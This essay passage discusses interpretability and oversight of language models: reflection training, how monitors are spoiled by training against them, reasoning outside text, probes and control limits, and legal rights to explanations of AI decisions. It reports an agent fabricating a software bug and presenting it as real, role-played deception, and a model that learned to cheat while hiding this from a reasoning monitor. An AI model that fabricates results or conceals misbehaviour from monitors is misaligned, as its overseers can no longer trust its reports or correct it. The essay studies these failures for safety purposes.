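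Counterfactual reflection training comes closer to a method for working on a model's reasons. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers began ten thousand tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, stopped each at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote its answers with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained it to give such answers without seeing the principles, but never trained it on how to do the tasks.

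The researchers tested the trained model on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, created one itself, and had to report its progress. A grader scored each report from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22. The same change left the untrained model's score at 0.25. In a second test, models played roles with secret instructions to deceive the user. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the directions for the ethical words raised it only to 0.23, so some of that improvement had another source.

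These results don't mean that the training makes a bad motive easier to see. The training may even make the Jacobian lens less informative, since words like "honest" now appear partly as a result of it.

### Why rewarding reassuring readings spoils them

A developer who sees a worrying reading from a monitor will be tempted to train the model until the reading goes away. That training rewards the model equally for changing its behaviour and for changing only what the monitor detects. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 90 of those runs along with 20 honest ones. Of the 890 runs the monitor doesn't flag, 10 involve cheating, or about 1%.

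Now suppose the developer penalises flagged runs. Cheating falls to 60 runs, but the monitor flags only 6 of them, along with 10 honest runs. Of the 984 unflagged runs, 54 involve cheating, or about 5%, which is five times the earlier rate. The developer sees flags fall from 110 to 16 and may conclude that the problem is nearly solved.

These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the effect. Dingeto cites work by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning led it to cheat and conceal the cheating in that reasoning. RECAP carries less of this risk because its classifiers test for neutral facts with known answers, so the model gains nothing by appearing innocent. The risk would be greater with a classifier that rewarded the model for showing no intention to deceive.

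Developers can cause a milder version of the problem without training on a reading. If they test twenty versions of a model and release the one with the cleanest readings, they favour versions whose faults the instruments miss. One precaution is to keep at least one instrument out of both training and model selection, and use it only for a final check.

### Keeping the reasoning in text

Developers can also try to make models do their most consequential reasoning in writing, where a monitor can read it. This assumes that long reasoning has to pass through text and that the text keeps roughly its ordinary meaning. METR's experiments with difficult clues support the first assumption for the models it tested, although the decline in monitorability with Astra suggests that it may not remain true. Reasoning in text is also less efficient than reasoning in vectors, where a model passes lists of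 numbers from one step to the next instead of choosing a token each time. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes models that reason in vectors as more efficient to run but harder for people to monitor.

A looped transformer is a smaller departure from the usual design. It runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token, so it can do more work between one piece of text and the next. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this, which counts the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through ordinary text. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, activations of $d$ numbers and a text of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

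$$L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\right).$$

With 60 layers, activations of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Running all the layers twice doubles it to 10,320. Passing vectors instead of tokens for 1,000 steps raises it from 5,160 to about 5.2 million. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

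A developer can calculate the depth from the design before training starts, so it is convenient to disclose or limit. But it doesn't show whether the text is readable, because heavy training could turn a model's written reasoning into gibberish without changing its depth. Redwood Research does, however, exclude text that a model has learned to use as a code for activations, including the output of a heavily optimised NLA, because such text can look like English without working like it.

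In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly called written reasoning a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety, and urged developers to study how to preserve it. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's position came under pressure in September 2026, after *The Information* quoted an anonymous source who said that Astra was a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that the model used loops.

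If that figure is right, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning and is far from reasoning entirely in vectors. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't work out Astra's depth from the comparison. Redwood Research considers greater depth a possible but unproven cause of Astra's lower monitorability. It wants developers to disclose how far their designs allow reasoning outside text. Some researchers go further and object to any loss of monitorability for the sake of performance, because a company that accepts a small loss makes it harder for its competitors to refuse further losses.

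### Safeguards that need no explanation

A detector can raise an alarm without anyone explaining the model's behaviour. It turns an activation into a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to stop the model or call a person. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test of this kind, which produced the Jacobian lens readings of "secretly" and "trick". The test gave models 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words related to deception ranked in the lens's top ten as the reply began. These words hardly ever appeared in a normal model but often did in one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training reduced the count without eliminating it, and the model still misbehaved on some coding tasks.

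Detectors don't depend on the model's words, but their developers still have to name what to look for and usually have to label examples of it, so there is no detector for a motive that nobody has thought of. Detectors also go out of date. Dingeto found that probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training, even though the information was still in the activations. A simple mathematical map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes without any new labels, but a developer has to know that the probes need correcting.

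Limits on behaviour assume the least about the gap between a model's reasons and its words, because they work equally well whether those reasons are unsaid or inexpressible. A model might be allowed to propose a change to a program but not install it, or to spend only up to a fixed sum. Other limits require a second system to test the work, or keep a copy of everything so that people can undo a mistake. Researchers in AI control design such arrangements to stay safe even if the model is trying to get round them. These limits make the model slower and less useful, and they can't prevent harm from actions they permit, such as giving subtly bad advice. Human approval also becomes a weaker safeguard as models do work that reviewers can't judge.

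### What people may ask of a stated reason

Courts have always worked without knowing the neural causes of a decision. A judge gives written reasons, and a higher court checks them against the law and the evidence. The reasons are useful because they commit the judge to applying the same argument in similar cases, and because someone who loses because of a bad argument can challenge it.

A model's stated reasons can create the same kind of commitment, and they are easier to test than a person's. A bank can put one application to a model thirty times with a single figure changed, which it could never do with a loan officer. This is enough for many purposes. If an applicant can't afford the loan, the refusal may be justified whatever happened inside the model.

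However, people also accept each other's reasons because they have long experience with other people. Šekrst and Geld give the example of someone who says cilantro tastes like soap. Nobody else can check this, but people are usually right about how things taste to them. A system that describes a model's states has no such track record. Institutions can also punish a judge who lies, and they know which hidden motives to look for, such as bribes and prejudice. A model might have a motive no one has thought to look for, and its copies could make the same bad decision in a million cases before anybody appeals. A good justification for one decision is therefore weak evidence that the model can be trusted to act unsupervised.

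The law mostly requires the kind of account that people give each other. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure or cases where other EU law already provides it.

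Under the 2024 text, Article 86 would start to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so postponing those rules would leave its practical effect uncertain.

Article 86 does not require an account of the model's internals, and a fluent but false self-explanation might appear to satisfy it. The explanation required under an older right, in data protection law, is easier to test. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested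 that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a prediction that somebody can check.

### One loan refusal

Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan applicant and gives the reason that repayments would take up 45% of her income. The bank runs the same application 30 times and gets 28 refusals. It then lowers the repayments to 30% of her income, changes nothing else, and runs the application 30 more times.

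If the gap is small, refusals might fall to 2, while changes to her postcode, employer or covering letter make almost no difference. The bank can then give her the stated reason, and she can act on it by asking for a smaller loan. She doesn't need to know whether the model did the arithmetic in some odd way, as Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

If the gap is large, refusals might fall only to 27, and perhaps no other single change would have much effect either. The model may be adding up thousands of small cues in the applicant's bank statements. "Your repayments are too high" would then be a false account of the refusal, even if a loan officer would think it a good reason. The bank can test whether her name or postcode matters, but many small cues could together stand in for her ethnicity, so it also needs to compare refusal rates between ethnic groups. To give her a true reason, the bank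 would have to hand the decision to a person or to a scoring rule simple enough to explain, and it would lose any accuracy the model's unexplained judgement had added.

More likely, the bank won't know how large the gap is. Refusals might fall to 17, which would mean that the repayments matter but something else does too, and the bank can't investigate every application. It could have a person review each refusal, give applicants only the reasons that have passed a test, and examine a random sample of cases every month to learn how often the stated reasons are the real ones. That may be enough for loans, since the bank can reconsider a refusal, but not for a model with permission to change the bank's security software, where one bad decision could be impossible to undo.
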